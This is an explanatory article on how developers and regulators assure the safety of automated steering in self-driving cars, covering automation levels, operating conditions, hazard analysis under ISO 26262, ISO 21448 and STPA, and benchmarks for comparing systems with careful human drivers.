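# Assuring the safety of automated steering in autonomous vehicles on public roads

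## How a car steers itself and what has to be shown about it

In automated steering, sensors, software and an electric motor control a road vehicle's direction in place of a driver's hands. The simplest systems keep a car in the middle of a motorway lane while the driver watches, and the most advanced steer a taxi through a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Assuring the safety of such a system means collecting evidence about how it steers in real traffic and arguing from that evidence that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Carmakers and their suppliers do most of this work before a car reaches the public, and regulators check some of it, but much of it continues for as long as the cars are in use.

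### Passing a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h along a street with one lane in each direction, each 3.25 m wide, and a delivery van stands at the kerb ahead. The van and its gap to the kerb take up 2.2 m of the lane. If the car is 1.9 m wide and leaves one metre of clearance beside the van, its far side will be 5.1 m from the kerb, well over the centre line. That leaves 1.4 m of street, which is too narrow for an oncoming car. So the car has to wait behind the van or find a gap in the oncoming traffic.

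Motional, a Boston company backed by Hyundai that develops driverless taxis, describes a typical chain of stages for handling a case like this in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). First, cameras pick up the van's shape and its flashing hazard lights, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software then turns these signals into an estimate of the road and the objects on it, such as a stationary van 40 m ahead and an oncoming car 140 m ahead. The software also has to work out whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue, because a car that pulls out around a queue at a red light drives straight at oncoming traffic.

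Meanwhile the car has to locate itself. Satellite positioning alone can be off by metres, so Motional's system also uses motion sensors and an onboard map of lanes, traffic controls and pedestrian crossings. An error of half a metre would use up half the clearance to the van. Prediction software then estimates where everyone else will be over the next few seconds, including the oncoming driver and anyone who might step out from in front of the van.

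The planner, the part of the system that chooses the path and speed, now calculates how much clear road the car needs to pass the van. Moving over takes about 20 m, passing the van about 11 m, and moving back another 20 m. That is about 51 m in total, or roughly six seconds at 30 km/h. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 m in that time, so it must be more than about 130 m away when the manoeuvre starts, plus a safety margin. The steering control software then converts the chosen path into wheel angles. To shift the car 2.5 m sideways in 20 m, the front wheels of an ordinary family car turn about four degrees to the left and then about four degrees to the right. The steering motor turns the wheels, and a sensor measures their actual angle. The whole loop repeats many times a second, so there is still time to change the plan if the van's door opens halfway through.

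Suppose the perception software has misjudged the speed of the oncoming car, which is actually travelling at 70 km/h. The car will cover 117 m in those six seconds, so the gap needed is closer to 170 m than to 130 m. The planner accepts a gap of 140 m, the control software follows the path to the centimetre, and the steering motor works correctly, yet the two cars meet in the same lane without any component having broken. The safety of the steering therefore depends on every stage before the motor, and showing that the motor works perfectly is only a small part of what a developer has to demonstrate.

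### Who has to watch the road

A human driver might catch that mistake, if the car has one and the driver is looking. The standard vocabulary for dividing driving between human and machine is the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written by the engineering association SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines the driving task as everything a driver does moment by moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task doesn't include choosing the destination. The taxonomy then defines six levels of automation according to how much of the task the human and the machine each perform.

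| Level | What the system does while it is on | Who watches the road | Who responds when it can no longer drive normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings and brief interventions | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | The whole driving task, under set conditions | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
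| 4 | The whole driving task, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | The whole driving task, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The most important distinction for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver assistance system steers or brakes, but a human must watch the road and stays responsible for the driving. At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software of an automated driving system do the whole driving task while the system is on, without a supervising driver. However impressive its steering looks, a car that drives through San Francisco for an hour without help is still at Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise.

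Two details of the scheme cause a lot of confusion. First, a level applies to the feature that is engaged, so one car can operate at Level 2 on a side street and at Level 3 in a motorway jam. Second, the levels describe the role that the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it. This is a reasonable definition, but a safety engineer must also consider what drivers actually do, because a Level 2 system whose drivers regularly look away lacks the backup that its level implies.

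Three more terms go with the levels. The *operating conditions* (engineers write "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which a developer designs the system, such as motorway jams below 60 km/h or one mapped city centre. *Fallback* is what happens when the system can no longer drive normally because something has failed or the car is leaving its operating conditions. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state a fallback is meant to reach.

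At Level 3, the fallback begins with a takeover request, which tells the human to resume driving. The system must then keep driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 systems can also stop the car safely by themselves in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but this does not make them Level 4, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs one, without human help. In SAE International's example, a driverless car has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for assistance. Stopping in the lane can also count as a minimal risk condition if nothing better is possible.

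### What is on the road in 2026

Level 2 is now common in new cars, at least in China, where 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had it by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). A demanding recent example is Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers from one address to another through city streets while the driver keeps watching. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reported that selected owners in California would get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the United States would follow in spring 2027. Mercedes markets the system as "Level 2++", but it is Level 2 under SAE International's scheme, which has no "Level 2++".

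Level 3 has become less available in the places where private buyers first got it. Mercedes launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023 and withdrew it in January 2026. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, described the withdrawal as temporary, and the company told WardsAuto that it was developing a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop it from the revised 7 Series because it considered Level 3 expensive and usable in few situations. In November BMW was still not offering it, citing weak demand, though Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, noted that development continues.

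The clearest working example of Level 3 is a pilot fleet in China. The Level 3 version of BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS won product approval in December 2025 and has run on designated routes since January, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. Xinhua reported that the fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October. Other companies are at an earlier stage. BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*), and General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

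Level 4 sounds harder but is further along, because a taxi company can choose the streets, maintain the cars and do without a human backup. Alphabet's Waymo had opened driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, Stumpf put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By the start of December, a fully driverless service had also recently started on the Las Vegas Strip (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). No Level 5 car exists.

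### Why steering is harder to make safe than braking

The usual remedy for a faulty machine is to switch it off. Braking offers something close to this, because a car can slow down and stop when there is doubt. Needless hard braking has its own dangers, above all a collision from behind, but it at least reduces the car's speed. Steering has no such safe setting because the correct angle depends on the road, so holding the wheels straight would be wrong on a bend.

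A car 1.9 m wide, rounding a bend with a 200 m radius at 80 km/h in a 3.5 m lane, crosses the lane line in about 0.8 seconds if the steering fails and the wheels return to centre. On a straight road at the same speed, an unwanted turn of one degree at the front wheels takes the car over the line in about three quarters of a second and moves it sideways by almost a full lane in a second and a half. These figures come from simple geometry and ignore tyre slip. Either too little steering or too much can put a car into oncoming traffic. A cap on how far or how fast the motor can turn the wheels is therefore only a partial safeguard, because it makes an unwanted swerve less dangerous but may also prevent a swerve needed to avoid a cyclist.

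Stopping does not always make the car safe. If a car loses its steering halfway through passing a van and brakes, it stops in the wrong lane, facing oncoming traffic. To reach a minimal risk condition, it has to keep steering after the fault.

Driver assistance leaves that job to the human. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 1 steering feature's camera fails, the feature displays a warning and disengages, and the driver must resume steering immediately. On the bend above, "immediately" means within 0.8 seconds. Levels 3 and 4 cannot rely on such a quick takeover, so the steering has to keep working after a fault. Engineers call this fail-operational design, as opposed to fail-safe design, in which a failed part drops into a harmless state. Motional duplicates the steering, the sensing of the steering angle and the power supply for this reason. It also fits a separate emergency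 braking system, with its own sensors and control hardware, that runs alongside the main software. An equivalent independent system for steering would be much harder to build, because an emergency brake only has to detect that something is in the way, while emergency steering would also need to find somewhere safe to go.

### Verification, validation and assurance

A developer has to show two things, which engineers treat separately. The first is that the system meets its specification, and checking this is called *verification*. If the specification requires one metre of clearance to parked vehicles and requires the wheels to reach the commanded angle within a tenth of a second, instruments on a test track can show whether the car meets both requirements.

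*Validation* determines whether a system that meets its specification is safe in real traffic. Motional takes its definition from an ISO systems engineering standard, which defines validation as showing, with evidence others can examine, that a system does what its intended use requires. For a driverless car, that use is driving on public roads without unreasonable risk. If the specification requires one metre of clearance beside a van, that may be too little when the van's driver is about to climb out backwards carrying a parcel. The car could keep exactly one metre away on every run, pass verification each time, and still hit the driver. Verification would not find the mistake because it only checks the car against the specification, and the specification itself would be wrong.

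*Assurance* is justified confidence in both answers. The emphasis falls on "justified". Motional reports more than two million autonomous miles without a crash for which its vehicle was at fault. How much confidence that record supports is a further question, and its answer depends on where the cars drove, whether a person was supervising, how often human drivers crash on the same streets, and how much the software has changed since. Developers usually set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Motional also has a department called Safety Assurance, whose narrower job is to monitor safety measurements, audit procedures and keep the register of known risks up to date.)

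Learned software makes all of this harder. Engineers write the rules in a conventional steering program, such as one that reports a fault if the measured angle differs from the commanded one by more than two degrees for 50 milliseconds. An engineer can read that rule, test it on either side of the threshold and sometimes prove that it always holds. A neural network that recognises vans has no written rule for identifying them. Training adjusts its millions of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will classify a new image.

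Verification is difficult because no one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead set a target, such as finding 99.9 percent of the pedestrians in a test set, but a network can meet that target and still miss nearly everyone in a situation that the test set barely covers. Validation is difficult because a network can fail where a person would not expect it to. For example, it might mistake a photograph of an empty street on the rear doors of a van for open road, while a human driver would find the van only mildly odd. Assurance is also harder to maintain because retraining the network to fix one mistake changes weights that affect everything else, so evidence about the old version no longer automatically applies to the new one. Motional runs every major software release through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving, which partly addresses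 this problem if the simulation contains the situations that matter.

Assurance has a natural order, though in practice developers go back and forth between the steps. They first describe the operating conditions, list the hazards, and decide how safe the system must be. They then check the sensors in bad conditions, the decisions that lead from perception to steering, and the car's behaviour after a fault or a takeover request. Next they test the system in simulation and on closed tracks, and then take measurements on public roads. The developer assembles the results into a safety case and decides whether to release the system. The authorities grant or refuse permission under rules that also help settle who is responsible for a crash. Once the fleet is in service, somebody has to keep monitoring it and correct the faults that appear only in real traffic.

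## Describing the operating conditions and listing the hazards

Whether something is a hazard depends on the conditions the car will drive in. A camera that loses sight of the lane lines on wet asphalt at night is not a hazard if the system is only used in dry daylight. Developers therefore describe the operating conditions before they list the hazards.

### Writing down where the car may drive

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA and partners for the UK Department for Transport, sets out what a description of a driverless vehicle's operating conditions should contain. The description should cover the road's surface, grip, gradient and width; fixed signs, markings and speed limits; temporary objects such as cones; the road users the car must react to; and the weather, light and airborne particles. It should also include any map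 or radio link the car relies on.

Below is a short description for an imaginary Level 4 taxi service. A real one would run to many pages.

| Attribute | Inside the operating conditions | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 22 km of listed streets in one district, all on the car's map | Every other road, including the ring-road tunnel |
| Roads and speed | One or two lanes each way, limits up to 50 km/h | Railway level crossings, gradients above 10 percent |
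| Surface and markings | Asphalt and cobbles; worn or missing lane lines where the map shows kerbs | Ice, unpaved ground, standing water deeper than 5 cm |
| Weather | Rain up to 10 mm an hour; above 4 mm an hour the car stays below 30 km/h | Heavier rain, lying snow |
| Light and visibility | Day, night with street lighting, low sun; visibility of at least 150 m | Failed street lighting; visibility below 150 m from any cause |
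| Road users | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, e-scooters, adults, children, wheelchair users, dogs, horses | None |
| Temporary changes | Cones, roadworks, a police officer directing traffic | Diversions onto unlisted streets |
| Data | Map less than 24 hours old | Older map |

It is hard to decide how detailed the description of operating conditions should be. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of an office robot whose description lists "doors". Lidar may not detect translucent doors, and the entry "doors" doesn't show whether there are any. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, they would list children separately from adults. But each added detail multiplies the number of combinations. Ten attributes with five possible values each give almost ten million, too many to analyse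 one by one.

The "None" in the row for road users is deliberate. The operator may never expect a horse, but it cannot keep horses off a public street, and the car may have to brake or swerve at once if one appears. HORIBA MIRA recommends always counting such hazards as inside the operating conditions. Otherwise a developer could leave horses out of the description and then skip testing for them as out of scope. Heavy rain is different because the car can usually respond by slowing down and stopping in an orderly way.

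### What a general description misses

The description above names actual streets. For driverless vehicles, HORIBA MIRA argues against using a general description instead, such as "urban roads with limits up to 50 km/h", which would let a developer run the service in any town that fits. Real streets differ in lane width, camber, junction angle and the wear on their markings. A steel drain cover may confuse the radar, or an object may briefly block the view into a junction. A small difference in the layout of the lines, even one a person wouldn't notice, can change how the car behaves. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry therefore don't show that a car is safe in Milton Keynes. Narrowing the general description doesn't solve the problem, because the streets will still differ if several places fit, and if only one place fits, the developer might as well name it.

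Some organisations HORIBA MIRA consulted disagreed, because they wanted to win approval once and then deploy anywhere. The company replied that human drivers get a general licence because they can make sense of unfamiliar roads, which machines could not be relied on to do, and that even train drivers must qualify for each route. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because Waymo's expansion to 14 cities suggests that much of the evidence from one city applies to the next. HORIBA MIRA already allowed for less local testing where a developer could show this. It is still right that some local hazards, such as the troublesome drain cover, can be found only by driving over them.

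### Noticing that the car is leaving its conditions

At Level 2, the driver has to notice when conditions become unsuitable, although no driver can tell 9 mm of rain an hour from 11 mm. At Levels 3 and 4, the system must detect this. Checking the street against the map is fairly easy, but many conditions have no dedicated sensor, so engineers use an indirect measure. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car estimates rainfall from the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. This works as long as the wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the permitted limit.

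Measurements are noisy and arrive late, so the car also needs a margin. Our taxi might treat 8 mm of rain an hour as its limit instead of 10, and resume only after the rain has stayed below 6 mm an hour for five minutes. Without that second threshold, it would stop and start repeatedly in a patchy shower. The drawback of the margin is that the taxi sometimes stops in rain it could have handled. Some events, such as a flash flood, can put the car outside its operating conditions before it can respond, so the developer must also decide how the car behaves once it is outside them.

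Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through this for a driverless truck that may use motorways except in heavy snowfall. The truck has to measure the snowfall correctly and recognise when it has left its permitted operating conditions. Their general template for the argument covered only those two steps, but for the truck they added a third that is easy to take for granted, which is that recognising the exit triggers the manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. They also suggest tracking how often trucks in service miss snowfall. If the rate is too high, the developer can change the sensors or narrow the operating conditions.

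### Rating faults with ISO 26262

Once the operating conditions are defined, analysts can list the hazards. To identify hazards caused by faults, they usually use the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Companies rarely publish these analyses, but in 2018 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published one for a generic lane-centring system at automation Levels 1 to 5.

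Its analysts began with 24 functions, such as calculating how much steering would bring the car back to its intended path. For each function they asked what would happen if it was lost, did too much or too little, worked intermittently, acted in the wrong direction, acted without a request or got stuck. They identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could endanger someone. Each of those 113 led to one or more of five hazards: too little steering, too much steering, unexpected loss of the system, a faulty handover between driver and system, and interference with other systems in the car.

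The analysts then combined each hazard with driving situations, 48 in this study, and rated every combination on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in that situation, from E0, practically never, to E4, more than a tenth of driving time.
- **Controllability** is whether the people involved can still avoid the harm, from C0, generally yes, to C3, difficult or impossible.

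A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. When all three ratings are 1 or higher, adding the digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Analysts assign each hazard the worst level it gets in any situation and restate the hazard as a safety goal that the design must meet. The level determines how strict the development has to be. At D, for example, the standard's usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation.

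### Unwanted steering at 100 km/h

Take a car on a straight country road at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, whose steering motor turns the wheels without any reason. Suppose the result is a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², about what a driver feels in a brisk bend. The radius of the curve is the speed squared divided by the sideways acceleration:

27.8² ÷ 3 ≈ 257 m

If we ignore tyre slip, the angle of the front wheels in radians is the wheelbase divided by that radius. For a wheelbase of 2.9 m:

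2.9 ÷ 257 ≈ 0.0113 radians, or about 0.65 degrees

A real car needs somewhat more angle because its tyres slip, but it is still a tiny movement. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. Starting with no sideways speed, it uses up that margin in:

√(2 × 0.8 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.73 seconds

NHTSA cites research in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a lane-departure warning, and other studies in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Even a 0.7-second reaction is too slow to keep the car in its lane. By then the car has moved 0.74 m sideways and is drifting at 2.1 m/s. If the driver steers back as hard as the motor steered away, stopping the drift takes another 0.7 seconds and another 0.74 m, which leaves the car almost 0.7 m over the line. This calculation also assumes that a warning sounds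 as soon as the motor starts to steer away, which is optimistic when the cause is software that detects no error.

A head-on collision at 100 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. Driving straight along such roads takes up well over a tenth of driving time, so exposure is E4. Most drivers could not prevent the car from leaving its lane, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. NHTSA reached the same result in a study of steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical link normally connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. The steering supplier JTEKT gives the same three ratings for ordinary electric power steering, so ASIL D, the strictest level, applies even to a car with no automation.

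The level of automation affects the rating more for the opposite hazard, too little steering. NHTSA rated this hazard B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an attentive driver, who can usually add the missing steering. It rated the hazard D at Level 2 with an inattentive driver and at Levels 3 to 5. A developer who assumes an attentive driver can therefore build a Level 2 system to a much lower standard. The agency rated both Level 2 cases because it had seen reports of drivers misusing such systems.

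NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for Levels 4 and 5, and it chose C3, the least controllable class, throughout. This is reasonable with nobody at the wheel, but it leaves only severity and exposure to distinguish one hazard from another. Any hazard that is both deadly and common is then rated ASIL D, so the ratings no longer help a developer decide which of these hazards needs the most work.

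The ratings also exclude any safeguards, such as a limit on the motor's force so that a driver can overpower it, or redundant steering hardware for cars without a driver. Those come later, as ways to meet the safety goal.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

NHTSA's lane-centring study left out cases where a sensor's electronics work but it misreads the road, for example in poor light. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these performance limits. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from a specification that doesn't cover what the car needs to do, or from components that don't perform well enough.

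Unwanted steering can also arise without a fault. Suppose roadworkers have ground off an old lane line that ran at an angle across the present lane. In low sun, the groove shines more brightly than the new paint. The camera works, the software follows the brightest line as it was trained to, and the motor carries out the steering command. The car may swerve as it did in the calculation, with no fault for the monitor to detect.

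Analysts using ISO 21448 look for weaknesses of this kind and the conditions that trigger them, here low sun on a ground-off lane line. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous scenarios need a remedy, and the standard lists several. The developer could change the system, perhaps by checking the camera's line against the map, or restrict the function, for example by keeping our taxi off that street when the sun is low. At Level 3, the car could hand over to the driver. Developers must also address foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages while using a Level 2 system.

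Scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, which a draft by ISO labels "Area 3", are harder. The developer tries to shrink this group by testing and driving to find more of them, but no procedure can establish that the search is complete. ISO 21448 requires an evaluation of the remaining risk, but it has no equivalent of ISO 26262's A-to-D scale. It also doesn't cover faults such as a broken motor, so a developer needs both standards. ISO is revising both. According to ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), part of the next ISO 26262, had become a draft international standard by October 2026, while the next ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July.

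### Looking for unsafe commands: STPA

A third method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), examines commands instead of components. The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, such as a crash. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the driver, the steering software, the motor and the sensors that report back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe case.

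NHTSA applied STPA to the same lane-centring system and found 48 unsafe commands. One is a command to switch off when the driver isn't paying attention. Many Level 1 and 2 systems do this to discourage inattention, but if the driver really is looking away, nobody is steering. A search for malfunctions can easily miss this case because the system is doing what its designers intended.

Another of the 48 is overcorrecting when steering back towards the intended path. One possible cause is electrical interference that corrupts the speed signal. Suppose the software calculates the wheel angle from the speed and has to make a gentle correction of 0.75 m/s². At 100 km/h, this takes about 0.16 degrees. If the signal wrongly reads 50 km/h, the software commands four times as much, about 0.65 degrees, because the angle it calculates is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This produces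 the swerve calculated above, even though the steering motor and lane camera are working correctly.

It is not entirely clear how much System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) added. It found one whole-car hazard that the search through malfunctions had missed, a car that neither driver nor system is steering, and the analysts decided that this was a case of a failed handover. STPA was more useful for finding causes. It listed 1,005 causal factors, about 600 of which were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the car, while NHTSA's conventional analysis of component failures listed 211 potential faults. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different categories. STPA also does not rate which of these many factors matter most, and the diagram of commands it relies on cannot show which patterns of light and paint will mislead a neural network.

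NHTSA's study shows one way to combine the methods. The analysts merged the hazards from both searches into one list, rated them with ISO 26262 and wrote the safety goals. They then went back to STPA and the component analysis to find causes. A developer adds performance limits under ISO 21448 to the same list. The steps repeat because barring the system from a street when the sun is low, for example, changes the operating conditions, which in turn changes the exposure ratings.

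### Hazards that nobody has listed

All three methods rely on people thinking of the hazards, so they miss any that nobody has thought of. Hawkins and colleagues accept this limitation for a setting as open as a city street, where there are too many possible scenarios to list. New technology also brings new hazards. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied driving software that accepts instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. They had to extend the ISO 26262 analysis to cover dangerous instructions, because a conventional list of functions would not have included refusing a passenger's instruction.

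Data collected on the road can add items to the list and give a rough idea of how many are still missing. In 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a rule for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The chance is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet has logged 20,000 encounters and 60 kinds have turned up only once, the next encounter has roughly a 1 in 330 chance of being of a new kind. The rule doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds are, and it holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, HORIBA MIRA warns that a survey made in summer misses winter weather and winter clothing.

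Restricting the operating conditions to 22 km of listed streets lets a developer inspect every junction, so the road layout should cause few surprises. Surprises can still come from people, since anyone can step, ride or drive into those streets, and from changes to the streets through wear, seasons and roadworks.

That leaves monitoring conditions while the car drives. HORIBA MIRA's example of a forgotten condition is volcanic ash. If nobody considered ash, the car has no limit for it and no instruction for what to do in it. But a limit can describe an effect instead of a cause. Our taxi stops when visibility falls below 150 m "from any cause", which covers ash, smoke and dust without naming them, provided the car measures visibility correctly. This protects against much that nobody foresaw, but not against the bright groove in the road. The groove doesn't reduce visibility, and the camera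 system may assign high confidence to the line it has detected, so the monitor gives no warning until the car is already leaving its lane.

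## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Some risk remains after a developer has dealt with every hazard it has identified, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The target cannot be zero crashes, because an automated car surrounded by other cars on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Developers and regulators have therefore proposed more modest targets, and a system can meet one while failing another.

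### Four targets

The most intuitive target is that automated cars should hurt fewer people than human drivers do now. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this target in 2017, and engineers call it a positive risk balance. One difficulty is that the human record includes people driving drunk, drowsy, distracted or recklessly, a point the Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues raised in 2022 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. A system could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

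The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets a higher standard in Regulation No. 157, which compares Level 3 lane-keeping systems with a "competent and careful" human driver.

A third target, the absence of unreasonable risk, comes from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It sets no crash rate, and what counts as unreasonable depends on society's moral standards. Developers usually apply it to one hazard at a time. The UN adopted wider rules for automated driving in June 2026. These require a system to be both free of unreasonable risk and as safe as a careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's report on the draft, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 157 combines the two requirements by defining unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully.

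The fourth target is that no group of road users should be worse off. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest thing to it in practice, a rule in Waymo's tests of evasive manoeuvres. The system must perform about as well as a model driver, or better, in each group of scenarios and road users, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for poor results for cyclists, for example. But the rule compares the system with a model in simulated conflicts, and it doesn't show whether cyclists will suffer more injuries than they do today.

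The invented figures below show how the targets come apart. They are serious injuries per 100 million km on the same streets.

| | Average human driver | Careful driver | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 36 | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 80 | 52 | 52 |

System A injures 20 percent fewer people than the average driver in every group, but a third more than the careful driver. System B injures fewer people overall than the careful driver, but more cyclists than human drivers do now. Keeping System B off the road would prevent serious injuries to three cyclists, but 51 other people would be seriously injured, which is a strong argument for allowing it. The argument against allowing it is that cyclists would bear an extra risk for a service they may never use.

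System C does better than the careful driver in every group. But suppose five of the eight cyclists it injured were hit because of a known software error that an update would remove. A developer who judges each hazard separately would call the risk from this error unreasonable, because it is so easy to avoid. System C would still pass under the definition in Regulation No. 157, which refers to the overall level of risk.

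For a Level 2 system, any of these targets has to apply to the driver and the system together.

### Putting numbers on a careful driver

To compare an automated system with a careful driver, engineers need a model of that driver that reacts to the same situation in the same way every time. Regulation No. 157 offers two such models as guidance. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too.

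In the first model, the driver is unconcerned by a car in the next lane until it strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds, and never steers.

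For example, suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, travelling at 30 km/h, moves into its path at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The gap between them closes at 8.3 m/s and shrinks by 9.6 m before the model driver starts braking. It shrinks by another 4.5 m while the braking builds up, and by 2.4 m more before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone. The crash counts as preventable if the gap at that moment is 17 m, but not if it is 15 m.

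The model driver's delay of 1.15 seconds is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. A car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s travels about 0.6 m before the model driver brakes, while one moving at 2 m/s travels 2.3 m and is almost entirely over the line by then.

The second model predicts whether the two paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² while a risk is building and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

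*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers replaced the human's braking with each model's response. The first model reacted in 34 of the events and braked later than the human in 27 of them. Its median delay was half a second. It crashed three times, always when the other car was moving sideways quickly. The second model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

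The volunteers were not picked for their skill, and two thirds of those in the sample were under 35. A model that crashes where they did not is hard to defend as competent and careful, and a system measured against it could pass despite crashes that ordinary people avoid. Thirty-eight events is a small sample, but the three crashes follow directly from the first model's fixed delay. The second model errs in the other direction and may classify a crash as preventable when a careful human would have had no reason to brake early enough to avoid it.

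Neither model can steer, and Olleja and colleagues had to exclude near-crashes in which the driver swerved. A crash that only swerving could have prevented therefore counts as unpreventable under both models. UNECE accepts that automated systems may avoid some crashes that the model drivers cannot, but the comparison gives manufacturers no reason to build systems that do.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

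Waymo built a model driver that can swerve as well as brake. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. No real driver is always this attentive. NIEON's response time depends on how the situation develops, and researchers fit it to recorded human reactions. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best, which no human driver can do.

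Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's Level 4 system in simulations of 16 conflicts reconstructed from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each conflict, the car had to react to another road user's dangerous move. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON.

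This is encouraging, but the difference is two crashes out of 16, and Waymo's own researchers built both the model and the simulation. Waymo (2022) said the study demonstrated a method and did not set exact specifications for the system.

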